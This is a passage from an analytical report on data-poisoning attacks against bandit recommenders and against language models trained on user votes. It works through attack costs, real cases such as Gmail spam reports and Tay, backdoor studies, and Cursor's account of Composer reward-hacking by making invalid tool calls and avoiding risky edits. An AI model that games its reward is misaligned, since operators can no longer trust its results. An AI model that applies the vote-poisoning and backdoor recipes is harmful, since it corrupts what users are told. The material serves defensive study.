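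*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that Exp3's guarantee does not protect it from an attacker who can alter rewards on their way to the learner. The guarantee concerns the rewards Exp3 receives, and the attacker controls those. In the paper's attack, every arm except the target gets the worst valid reward, and the target's rewards are mostly left unchanged. The attacker needs to know only how fast the learner's regret grows. Every altered reward stays within the valid range, so a check for impossible values would not detect the attack.

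If the target's reward always stays a fixed distance above the worst value, the total change the attacker makes to the rewards over T rounds grows no faster than the learner's regret, which is on the order of √T for Exp3. Without that condition, the attacker sometimes has to raise the target's reward slightly, and the total change against Exp3 grows with T^0.75. For 100,000 rounds, these totals are about 320 and 5,600, ignoring constant factors. Ma and Zhou prove that the total cannot grow more slowly for any attack that works without knowing the algorithm. They also note that the attack requires smaller changes to the rewards and works better as the learner's regret guarantee improves.

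They also point out that regret doesn't measure everything an attacker may want. Suppose two products have the same click rate and a fair recommender would show each half the time. A seller who gets his own product shown every time has gained a lot at his rival's expense, but the recommender has lost no clicks. An algorithm could keep its regret low throughout such an attack.

Zuo's paper aims for a fixed share of the best possible reward, such as 99%, instead of low regret. Earlier work had shown that if a learner's regret normally grows more slowly than T, the number of rounds, an attacker can make it lose an amount proportional to T with total corruption that grows more slowly than T. Zuo presents two algorithms that can come as close to 100% as the operator likes, provided the total corruption grows more slowly than T. They draw on a model from behavioural economics in which people choose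 better options more often, but not always.

To have this protection, Zuo's algorithms must, at least in some cases, keep losing a constant share of the reward even when nobody is attacking. If they had low regret without an attacker, the earlier result would apply to them, and an attacker could control them with little total change to the feedback.

The news site already makes a similar trade with its constant exploration. It gets 960 of a possible 1,000 clicks a day, or 96%, and an attacker who wants to keep B in front has to erase about 40 clicks a day. The two numbers match for a reason:

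> clicks lost to exploration = 1,000 showings of B × a gap of 0.04 = 40
> clicks the attacker must erase = 1,000 showings of A × a gap of 0.04 = 40

For each click the site loses by exploring, the attacker has to erase one more. If the site gradually reduced its exploration toward zero, it would recover most of the 40 clicks, and an attacker would soon have almost no clicks left to erase.

### Changing the action or the context

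An attacker who can't alter rewards may still be able to swap the article the reader sees, so that the learner records the response under the wrong article. Liu and Lai (2020) worked out such an attack on UCB in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*. Suppose the news site also has an article C with a click rate of 2%, and the attacker wants to promote B. If the attacker shows C whenever the learner picks A, the learner's average for A drifts towards 2%, well below B's 6%.

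The attacker doesn't know at first which article is the worst. They keep their own averages, based on what readers actually saw, and swap in the article with the lowest plausible click rate. Most of the swaps soon go to C. The number of swaps grows with log T, as in the attacks on rewards, but rises steeply if the target is only slightly better than the worst article. Liu and Lai prove that if the target is the worst article, no attack of this kind can make UCB pick it almost always with only on the order of log T swaps.

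Their defence resembles that of Xu and colleagues. The learner first tries every arm a certain number of times, then adds to each score the largest amount by which the swaps could have lowered it. If the operator knows an upper limit on the number of swaps, regret grows in proportion to that limit or to log T, whichever is larger. An operator can estimate the limit from a log of what the page finally displayed, but only if the attacker can't write to that log too.

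In *context tampering*, the attacker changes the description of the visitor or the articles before the learner chooses. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, study an attacker who sees the contexts and the choices but never the rewards. The attacker trains a model on these observations to imitate the learner, then uses it to find small changes to the context that would lead to a bad choice. The attacker retrains the model regularly because the learner keeps changing.

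The attack on contexts provably raises the learner's regret at least in proportion to the number of contexts altered, apart from a smaller term for the learner's ordinary regret. This guarantee is weaker than those for attacks on rewards, where about 100 changes can spoil nearly 100,000 choices. In tests on three real datasets, including Yelp restaurant reviews and MovieLens film ratings, the attack caused 2.8 times as much regret as other attacks, and the learner picked the attacker's target 1.7 to 2.5 times as often. The tests covered five learners based on neural networks, which are closer to current recommenders than learners that use plain averages.

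The attacker must act before the learner chooses, which is why Telikani and Gandomi consider context tampering harder to carry out than attacks on rewards or actions. But at a site like MSN, several older services write parts of the context, and someone with access to one of them has plenty of time. Checking the rewards wouldn't reveal the attack, because they are genuine. Recomputing the choice from the logged context wouldn't reveal it either, because the learner did make that choice for the false context. The operator would have to compare the logged context with an independent copy from the service that produced it, and if the attacker controls that service, the two will match.

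## An outsider who can only submit feedback

Anyone who reads the news site can add to its training data by clicking on an article. An outsider can't read the log or erase honest readers' clicks. Because a click is worth only 1, they also can't use the single huge deduction that defeats UCB in theory. They need an account, a visit or at least a message for every record, which limits how many they can submit.

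Unlike an in-transit attacker, the outsider may be able to submit feedback on any arm at any time, not just on the one the learner has picked. Zeng and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) call this kind of attack *fake data injection*.

### 45 records or 410 visits

How much this freedom helps depends on what the site checks. Suppose that the news site accepts any message reporting a click on an article, without checking whether it showed the article to the sender. Each invented record then adds one click and one showing. To put B ahead of A, the attacker needs more than

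> B's records × the gap / (1 − A's average) = 1,000 × 0.04 / 0.9 = 44.4

invented clicks. With 45, B has 105 clicks in 1,045 showings, or 10.05%. An attacker who can't see the day's totals would need about 63 to be 98% sure of success.

They could instead invent showings of A without a click. This takes more than

> A's records × the gap / B's average = 9,000 × 0.04 / 0.06 = 6,000

records. A has nine times as many records as B, which accounts for part of the difference. The rest comes from the low click rates. A false record pulls an average towards its own value, and B's 6% is much further from 1 than A's 10% is from 0. On a site where most ratings are good, bad ratings move an average further, so an attacker would do better to run down the competitors.

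A site built like MSN's accepts a click only if its event key matches a real visit. The outsider then has to open the page and wait for B, which appears one time in ten. They click when they see B and leave when they see A. After about 410 visits, 41 of them ending in a click on B, the log looks like this:

> B: 101 clicks in 1,041 showings = 9.70%
> A: 900 clicks in 9,369 showings = 9.61%

The other 369 visits also help the attacker, because the site records each one as a showing of A without a click. A site that weights each click by 1/p would also favour B, since B's clicks count for 101/0.1 = 1,010 and A's for 900/0.9 = 1,000. But an outsider who never clicked on anything would lower both averages in the same proportion, so the favourite would not change.

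Matching clicks to visits raises the attacker's work from 45 messages to 410 visits, about 4% of a day's traffic. It doesn't prevent the attack, and the site still loses 320 clicks the next day.

Keeping B in front is harder for an outsider than for an attacker who can alter records in transit. Once B is the favourite, the site shows it about 9,000 times a day and shows A 1,000 times. The in-transit attacker can erase 41 of A's 100 daily clicks. An outsider can't erase clicks and would have to submit 667 false records a day of users seeing A without clicking. Clicks can also be added to B, but this takes about 400 false records a day, nearly nine times as many as on the first day. If the site matches clicks to visits, the outsider must make about 400 visits a day and click on B in about 360 of them.

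### Why the learner may not correct the error

The news site retrains on the latest day only and keeps showing A to one visitor in ten, so A returns to the front as soon as the attacker stops. Many bandit algorithms explore less as they learn, so they can take far longer to recover. Zeng and colleagues show that once false records have pushed an arm's average low enough, the learner's exploration rule stops testing that arm, and the error remains because no genuine feedback arrives to correct it.

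For UCB, the condition behind the bound on the in-transit attack gives a rough idea of how long this can last. If an arm has n records and an average g below the target's, its uncertainty bonus can't make up the gap before round

> t = exp(n g² / 9σ²)

With σ = 1/2, UCB would not test an arm with 346 records and an average 0.3 below the target's until about round 1,000,000, or about round 9,000,000 if the arm had 400 records. The time grows exponentially with the number of records, and UCB counts fake records like any others. A false low rating therefore both lowers the arm's average and shrinks the bonus UCB adds for uncertainty.

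The number of fake records needed to keep UCB away from an arm therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, as in the in-transit attacks. Zeng and colleagues extend the argument to Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy by bounding how often each algorithm can return to an arm that looks worse than another. For epsilon-greedy, the bound depends on the number of random picks still to come, which is small if exploration fades.

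Low click rates make this kind of suppression difficult, because A's average can be at most 0.06 below B's true click rate. At that gap, A would need about 8,600 records, real and fake combined, to keep UCB from testing it for a million rounds.

The theorem on UCB also requires the target's true average to exceed the lowest possible reward by a margin. For rewards between 0 and 1, such as clicks, the basic margin is more than 3, so the condition can't hold. Zeng and colleagues offer a weaker condition, in which the margin shrinks as the learner collects records on the target. If the target is close to the minimum, the attacker can also add good ratings to it, as Zeng and colleagues do in *Beyond Reward Suppression*. Each good rating helps the target against every competitor, instead of harming only one as a bad rating does.

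### The MovieLens test

Zeng and colleagues tested fake data injection on ten films from the MovieLens dataset. They treated each rating as a 0 or a 1, and used each film's average to simulate viewers' reactions. UCB chose among the films for a million rounds while the attacker promoted the least popular one. Over 20 repetitions, UCB chose the promoted film 99.68% of the time. Once the attacker began submitting fake ratings for another film, UCB never chose that other film again.

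For comparison, the researchers submitted the same number of fake ratings for each film, with the same values, but at random times. UCB then chose the least popular film only 0.02% of the time, probably because by a random point in a million rounds, a popular film has often collected so many genuine ratings that the fakes hardly move its average. The number of fake records alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger. New items and systems are most at risk. If the news site had shown an article 20 times and recorded one click, two invented clicks would lift it above A.

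A limit on sudden bursts of ratings may not stop the attack, because another version, which never added more than ten fake ratings for a film at once, also reached 99.68%.

In a separate simulation against Thompson sampling, the attack reached 99.99% with an average of about 18 fake records in a million rounds. The rewards in that test had very little noise, much less than clicks do, so a handful of records was enough to narrow the algorithm's estimates.

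The main limitation of these experiments is that the learner accepts everything. It has no filter, nobody audits the data, and the attacker doesn't risk losing an account. The model also leaves out users' identities and the similarities between users that many recommenders rely on, and it covers only learners that ignore context. The 99.68% therefore measures what can happen without a defence, and is weak evidence of how often a real attack would succeed.

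The attacker in these tests also knows the algorithm and each film's current average and number of records, and uses them in the calculation. A restaurant guide may publish its average ratings and the number of reviews, but a news site seldom publishes click rates. An outsider who had to guess such figures would need extra records as a safety margin.

Genuine feedback from outside the recommender makes the attack harder too. For example, people rate restaurants they found through friends or by walking past. Zeng and colleagues note that if such ratings arrive at a steady rate, the attacker may have to add fakes at a steady rate as well. An operator who collects some feedback independently of the algorithm's choices therefore has a source of correction that UCB lacks.

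### Outsiders with less information

Attacks on more complicated recommenders assume less knowledge. In *IndirectAD* (2025), the attacker doesn't know the recommender's algorithm or its full training data, and trains a substitute on a publicly available part of the data. They can create accounts that click on or buy items, up to 0.1% of the user base, which would be 10,000 accounts on a service with ten million users. The attack is feasible only if the service lets someone open that many accounts, so limits on accounts matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

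*The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) studies an outsider who submits no false feedback and only publishes posts on a social network. The victim is an AI agent that browses the feed and likes posts on a user's behalf. The simulated feed ranks each post by its similarity to the user's profile, and raises the score of posts that resemble the five most recent likes. The attacker starts with posts that closely match the profile and gradually moves to posts that match it less. As the agent likes some of them, those likes make the later posts rank higher.

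Xing and colleagues found that the feed could then include posts that would otherwise have been too dissimilar to appear. They simulated one user at a time, with 2,000 ordinary posts and no influence from other people's likes, so the results may not carry over to a real network. The attack also changes the user's history, not the ranking model. But if the network later trained on those likes, a check for forged feedback would not flag them, because the agent really did like the posts.

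### Spam filters, ratings and Tay

The best-documented real attacks of this kind were on Gmail's spam filter. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen's *The War Against Spam*, an early account from inside Google, describes how the filter used feedback from users. Gmail counted the spam and legitimate mail from each sender, based on both automatic classification and users' clicks on "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". It used these counts to give each sender a reputation, and immediately marked mail from senders with very low reputations as spam. Another part of the system learned new rules from the same user reports.

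Many users rarely or never reported anything, and many hardly ever looked in their spam folder. Genuine "Not Spam" clicks were therefore scarce, like the news site's records on B, and there would have been few to outweigh false ones. Google also needed the system to learn quickly from few examples, because a spam campaign could change within hours. Such a system can also learn quickly from false reports. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers were already using programs to create thousands of accounts, and getting people to solve the puzzles meant to prevent this.

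Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Google's spam filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein led the company's anti-abuse research team, so this is first-hand evidence that outsiders deliberately try to poison a deployed learner. He doesn't give the number of false reports or say how much spam got through as a result, so his account doesn't establish how well the attacks worked.

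Researchers had already shown that spam filters were vulnerable in principle. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. They could also stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

In Bursztein's other example, a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Apple's and Google's app stores in 2017. This was an attack through feedback, but he doesn't say whether any model trained on the ratings. False one-star ratings lower an app's published average even if no machine learning is involved.

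He also warns against blaming whoever benefits from fake feedback. Google saw many cases in which attackers boosted legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get an innocent person punished. If the news site found 45 invented clicks on B, it would have reason to remove them but no proof that B's author had sent them.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous but less certain case. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 to learn from conversations, and soon withdrew it because it posted racist and offensive messages. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) presents this as data poisoning by a coordinated group that exploited a feedback loop. But people reportedly produced some of the tweets just by asking Tay to repeat their words (The Hacker News, *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay*, 2016), which requires no training.

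Tay generated other offensive replies itself. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but didn't describe the vulnerability. Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000 tweets. Tay shows that a crowd can quickly make a public chatbot misbehave, but how much of the misbehavior came from poisoned training is unknown. Later research on language models that learn from users' votes provides better evidence, because the researchers could inspect the training.

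### The campaigns of 2026

The activists TechRadar describes as a "poison AI" movement want to damage future models by spoiling the web pages that developers collect. They don't need a feedback button, but like other outsiders, they can only add material and hope that developers train on it.

*Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes Poison Fountain, a project started in January 2026 that gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead web crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say openly that they want to damage it. According to an anonymous source, some of them work for major American AI companies. Landymore notes that nobody knows how many sites will take part or whether AI companies can easily filter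 out the material.

Members of a Reddit group, also founded in January, posted a false story that President Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after the vice president bit him. For some time, DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated the story when people asked whether the president was dead. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes the model as having absorbed the story.

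That description probably confuses a search-based answer with something a model learned in training. A search-based answer summarizes pages that the search engine finds when somebody asks a question, so it can repeat a new post even if no model has trained on that post. An operator can repair such an answer by removing the page from the results, and DuckDuckGo's answer appears to have changed since. If a model had learned the story in training, removing the page would not be enough, and the developer would have to correct or retrain the model.

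Neither campaign has a documented effect on a trained model. They could still have one later, since a few hundred documents were enough in the Anthropic study, and a model released next year may train on pages from this year. A developer can't simply leave out Reddit, because its posts are a valuable source of human writing. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI companies accept some poisoned data to get the rest. Reddit says its improved detection has caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, but it has taken no action against the group because it considers the group's posts satire.

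### How often companies meet poisoning

Survey results differ widely. In 2025, the polling firm Censuswide asked 3,001 security managers in the United States and Britain about attacks on their organisations. The survey was carried out for ISMS.online, a company that sells a data privacy and compliance platform. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) and Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* both cover this survey and report that 26% of respondents worked for organisations that had suffered data poisoning.

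Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, found far less when they asked people to describe what had happened. Of the 139 practitioners in their sample, 24 said that someone had bypassed one of their AI systems. Only five described an attack on machine learning, and two of those (1.4% of the whole sample) described poisoning.

One of the two wrote vaguely about systems that someone had retrained to give false outputs. The other described employees of a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and delayed or sabotaged the work. These employees were insiders, so the survey contains no clear case of poisoning by an outsider. Several of the other incidents were ordinary security problems, such as stolen computing power. One participant described an accident that looked like poisoning. A badly configured filter had let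 a very common family of malware make up too much of the training data, and the new model performed worse than the old one.

The practitioners also explained why they thought poisoning was irrelevant to them. The most common reason was that nobody outside the organisation could reach the training data. Others doubted that anyone would have a motive, or pointed to people who check the data by hand. These are good reasons for a hospital that trains on its own clinical studies, but not for a system that trains on strangers' clicks.

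The difference between 26% and 1.4% has several possible causes. The surveys were three years apart and covered different professions. A manager who only has to tick a box may count fake reviews, spam or a suspected incident, whereas researchers can judge what happened from a written description. Neither method can count poisoning that nobody noticed. The smaller survey is better evidence about individual incidents, but it underrepresents the systems most at risk, as only 6.5% of its participants used reinforcement learning, which includes bandit algorithms.

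Surveys of how much people worry about poisoning are even less useful for estimating how often it happens. In Darktrace's *The Attack Surface*, 34% of respondents named risks to the integrity of models, including poisoning, among their main worries about AI, and 61% named exposure of sensitive data. An earlier survey of 28 organisations, cited in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), found that they feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. Grosse and colleagues included an invented threat, training data that deletes a model, in their questionnaire. Participants rated it less relevant than the real threats, but some still reported high concern about it.

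Poisoning may also be rarer than the research suggests, because an attacker who doesn't know which model and training method the operator uses may fail. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* found that published attacks on image classifiers and similar models often succeed only with particular, sometimes unrealistic, choices of both. This argument is weaker for systems that average clicks, since the news site's attacker needs only simple arithmetic and a rough idea of the totals.

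On this evidence, poisoning seems generally rare among companies, especially those that control their own data. But it can be routine where the public can submit feedback and attackers can make money from the result, as Gmail shows. An operator of such a system should plan for attempts even if the average company has never seen one.

### The three attackers compared

An operator may face more than one kind of attacker, and each would leave different evidence. The figures below are estimates of what an attacker would need to make B the news site's favourite on an average day. They assume the site retrains each night on that day's records.

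| | Stored-data attacker | In-transit attacker | Feedback-only attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Reads and edits the collected records before the update | Sees each choice and alters its feedback before the learner gets it | Adds feedback, but can't change anyone else's |
| Arms within reach | Any arm in the log | Only the arm just picked | Any arm, or only those the site serves to them if it matches clicks to visits |
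| Knowledge | The whole batch; in most studies, also the algorithm | Past choices and true rewards, but not what later visitors will do | What the public can see; Zeng and colleagues also assume the algorithm, averages and record counts |
| Cost on the first day | 41 edits | 41 changes, or a few more because the day's totals are unknown | 45 invented clicks, or about 410 visits with 41 clicks on B |
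| Cost on each later day | 41 edits | 41 changes, or a few more | About 400 invented clicks, or about 400 visits with some 360 clicks on B |
| Trace left | Stored records differ from earlier copies, if the operator kept any | The reward the learner received differs from the one the browser sent, if the operator logged both | Extra records, and the accounts and network addresses behind them, if the pipeline keeps that information |

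## Language models trained on their users' feedback

A user who wants to promote a false claim in a chatbot can prompt the model to state it, whereas a reader who wants to promote article B on the news site has to wait until the site shows it. The user's prompt becomes the context in the training record, and their vote becomes the reward. The prompt also strongly influences the model's answer.

### From a vote to a changed model

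The feedback may be a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the user's decision to keep or delete a code edit, or the user's next message, which a program has to classify as thanks, a complaint or something in between. The operator converts the feedback into a number for use in training.

*KTO*, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, is a method that works with single votes. For each rated answer, it changes the model so as to reduce

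> 1 − σ(β × f × (g − z))

where f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and g is the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become since training began. The other symbols matter less: z measures how far the model has moved overall, β is a setting, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. After an upvote, training makes the answer likelier, and after a downvote, less likely. The formula doesn't take into account who voted or whether the answer was true. A related method, *DPO* (direct preference optimisation), learns from pairs of answers in which the user preferred one to the other.

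The news site keeps a separate average for each article, so a false click on B changes only B's average. A language model uses the same parameters for every answer, so training on one conversation can change its answers in others. Operators want this because it lets a model improve for people who never vote, but it also lets one person's feedback affect everybody who uses the model. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and it had a single default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

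### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. Software on the user's computer records how the user responds to Composer's work, and Cursor's data pipeline converts these responses into rewards. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (words and parts of words) from interactions with the current version. Cursor uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights, then tests the new version for significant regressions on several test suites, including its own CursorBench. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

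The short cycle keeps the training data *on-policy*, meaning that all or nearly all of it comes from the version that Cursor is about to change. Data from an older version would make Cursor more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh feedback is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of it to make progress. Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions (an A/B test). Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%.

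Composer's weights carry over from one cycle to the next, unlike the news site's daily averages, so a false signal in one batch can still affect the model in later cycles.

Cursor also reported two cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded records with invalid calls, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor saw through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

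Neither case required false feedback. The first came from a rule for handling incomplete records, much like the news site's rule of recording a 0 when no click arrives. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder for a model to get away with among real users than in simulated tests, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. This argument is good for faults that users can see and dislike, but it is weaker for insecure code that runs correctly, and it doesn't cover users who reward bad code on purpose.

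### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI didn't want this behaviour. Users' votes had helped to cause it, although nobody was attacking the model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the votes probably increased the flattery further.

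This was OpenAI's early assessment, and the votes were not the only possible cause. The same update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The case is therefore good evidence that votes can help change a deployed model's behavior, but it doesn't show how much they would have changed it by themselves.

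OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The automated tests didn't measure flattery, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. OpenAI uses votes as one of the measures in its A/B tests, so a model that had learned to win votes could be expected to do well in them, and an independent check would have needed a different measure.

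The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results look good.

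### What one user's votes can do

The flattery came from many users voting for answers they liked. Hillel and colleagues asked whether a single user could use the same kind of feedback to implant something specific. Their attacker can write prompts and vote on the answers, but can't write answers or edit the training data.

An upvote can reinforce only an answer that the model has given, and it has little effect on an answer the model always gives, since that answer can't become much more likely. The attacker therefore asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it comes up. The attack is more effective if the prompt also includes the question that later users would ask, because the model then learns to connect the false statement with that question.

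GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer to such requests 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B-beta 68%. At Qwen's rate, an attacker would need about 430 prompts to collect 200 upvotes. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only for this compliance check. They ran the training experiments on the two smaller models, which have about seven billion parameters each, and their main results are for Zephyr.

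The standard training set had 2,000 records, of which 200 (10%) were the attacker's. The rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. After training with KTO, the researchers asked about the implanted material without the request to choose at random:

| What the attacker implanted | Chose the attacker's answer from two options | Gave it in an open-ended reply |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, the "wag" | 65%, up from 5% | Only with far more poisoned records |
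| False financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 | 81%, up from 34% | Only with far more poisoned records |
| Code that skips a security check on web connections | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice figures are less alarming than they look, because a model guessing between two options would be right half the time. The wag's rise from 5% to 65% is large, but it doesn't mean that the model would reliably treat the animal as real. In open-ended replies, the model went back to its earlier answers about the wag and the financial news, even when 40% of 5,000 records were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 of 10,000 records poisoned, it gave poisoned replies 16% of the time.

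The insecure code is the most worrying result, since 60% of open-ended replies contained the flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that an attacker can more easily strengthen a model's existing tendency than replace its knowledge. The insecure setting is a normal option in a popular Python library, so the attacker only had to make the model use it more often.

Access to the training data would help the attacker much more than voting alone. When the researchers inserted the question and false answer about the wag directly into the records, as a stored-data attacker could, the model chose the false answer 97% of the time and gave it in 93% of open-ended replies. Its score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Scores were also stable after the vote-only attacks, so a general test of ability would not have revealed the poisoning.

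The attack was much weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable to KTO's, but they report only 11% for the multiple-choice questions, relative to the original model, and 5% for open-ended replies. The experiment shows that the weakness isn't confined to one training method, though the choice of method seems to matter a lot.

The set-up also differed from commercial training. A script assembled the records and assigned the votes, so no real user took part. Training used *LoRA*, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. No filter screened the votes, and they were the only reward signal, whereas at OpenAI they normally compete with a main signal. Hillel and colleagues describe the changes as durable because they appeared in new contexts, but they didn't test whether the changes would survive another round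 of training on honest feedback. The results show that votes alone can implant a behaviour in a small model, but not how many votes an attacker would need against ChatGPT or Composer.

### Whether more honest data dilutes the poison

Operators often assume that a few malicious users don't matter among millions of honest ones. This is partly right for the news site, because its click rates depend on the share of clicks that are false.

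The assumption fails for at least some attacks on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers, who included staff of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

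The backdoor worked at every model size tested when the training text included 250 poisoned documents, but at none when it included 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for a 600-million-parameter one.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to learning from feedback. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Whether the attack worked depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the number of clean ones, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave the same result.

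A likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger and so, unlike honest visits to the news site, provides no evidence against the attack. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. When they added 10,000 ordinary records to their 100 poisoned ones, the model still gave the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice answers, compared with 34% without any poison. They think the poisoned records all push the model the same way, while feedback on other subjects pushes it in unrelated directions.

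More honest data therefore helps mainly if it bears on the same question as the poisoned data. Thousands of votes on recipes and essays do little to correct a false claim about the stock market, but votes from people who asked about the stock market and noticed the error might correct it. Hillel and colleagues didn't test this. A rare subject would be the easiest target because few honest users would ask about it, much as the news site's attacker prefers the article with few records.

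The count of 250 is specific to a simple backdoor in fairly small models. Anthropic notes that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models or more harmful behaviour. Clean training can also weaken a backdoor. In one test, Souly and colleagues gave an existing model five batches of poisoned text near the end of its 143,000-batch training run, and the backdoor faded slowly over the following clean batches. The backdoors they planted in pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. User feedback arrives after that stage, so an operator can't count on that training to remove poison introduced through votes.

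Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set, not the number of documents needed. A chatbot that trains on users' votes makes this easier, because every user can contribute to the training data.

### A guarantee for majority votes

Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, prove that with a different kind of training, the number of false votes an attacker needs does grow with the amount of data. Their method, BBoxER, makes a small change to a model and compares the new version with an old one. In the case they analyse, there are b rounds. In each round, s people vote for one of the two versions, and the majority's choice becomes the basis for the next round. Individual votes affect the model's weights only by helping to decide which version wins.

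Suppose the attacker can change m votes in a round. They can reverse the result only if the honest count is within m votes of a tie, and there are at most 2m + 1 such counts. The attack is easiest if people have no preference between the versions, and then each of those counts has a probability of at most √(2/(πs)), or about 0.8/√s. Adding these up over all the rounds gives

> chance that the attacker alters the final model ≤ b × (2m + 1) × 0.8/√s

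Labiad and colleagues give half this value because they underestimate the chance of a tie. For 100 votes, their formula gives 4%, but the chance of an exact 50–50 split is 8%. After the correction, the number of votes an attacker must change to reach a given bound still grows with the square root of the total. In a single round, the bound reaches 50% when the attacker changes about 31 of 10,000 votes, about 313 of a million, or about 3,100 of 100 million.

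The guarantee weakens quickly over many rounds. With 100 rounds of a million votes each, changing three votes per round is enough to raise the bound above 50%. At the scale of the paper's main experiments, which used 7,473 training problems and often 150 rounds, changing one vote per round raises the bound above 100%, where it no longer guarantees anything.

But under the theorem, any change to the final model counts as a success for the attacker, even a switch between two versions that people like equally. Getting a version that people dislike chosen is much harder. If 55% of a million voters prefer one version, an attacker who wants the other has to change about 50,000 votes or add about 100,000. The number of votes needed grows in proportion to the number of voters, as it does for the news site's averages.

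The two results don't conflict, because the data affect the models in different ways:

| | Souly and colleagues | Labiad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the model | An adjustment to the weights from each batch of examples | The winner of each comparison |
| What the attacker controls | The content of some training examples | Some votes between two versions that the method proposed |
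| Effect of honest data | Little, because it doesn't contain the trigger | Every honest vote counts in the same comparison |
| Evidence | Experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters | A proof, with no poisoning experiment |

The guarantee doesn't apply to Cursor's loop or the training methods in Hillel and colleagues' study, because they adjust the weights directly. BBoxER also wouldn't remove a backdoor already present in the model it starts from.

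The method also learns little from each round. In one test on school maths problems, it raised the score of Llama 3.1-8B from 54.4% to 60.0%, and each round required a pass through all the training problems. Labiad and colleagues propose it as an addition to ordinary training, and suggest that an operator could run it on A/B tests with very many users. The operator could then reserve direct training for data from known sources and let the public choose only between finished versions of the model. Nobody has yet shown that this would improve a large commercial model as much as direct training on feedback does.

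### Small models that retrain every night

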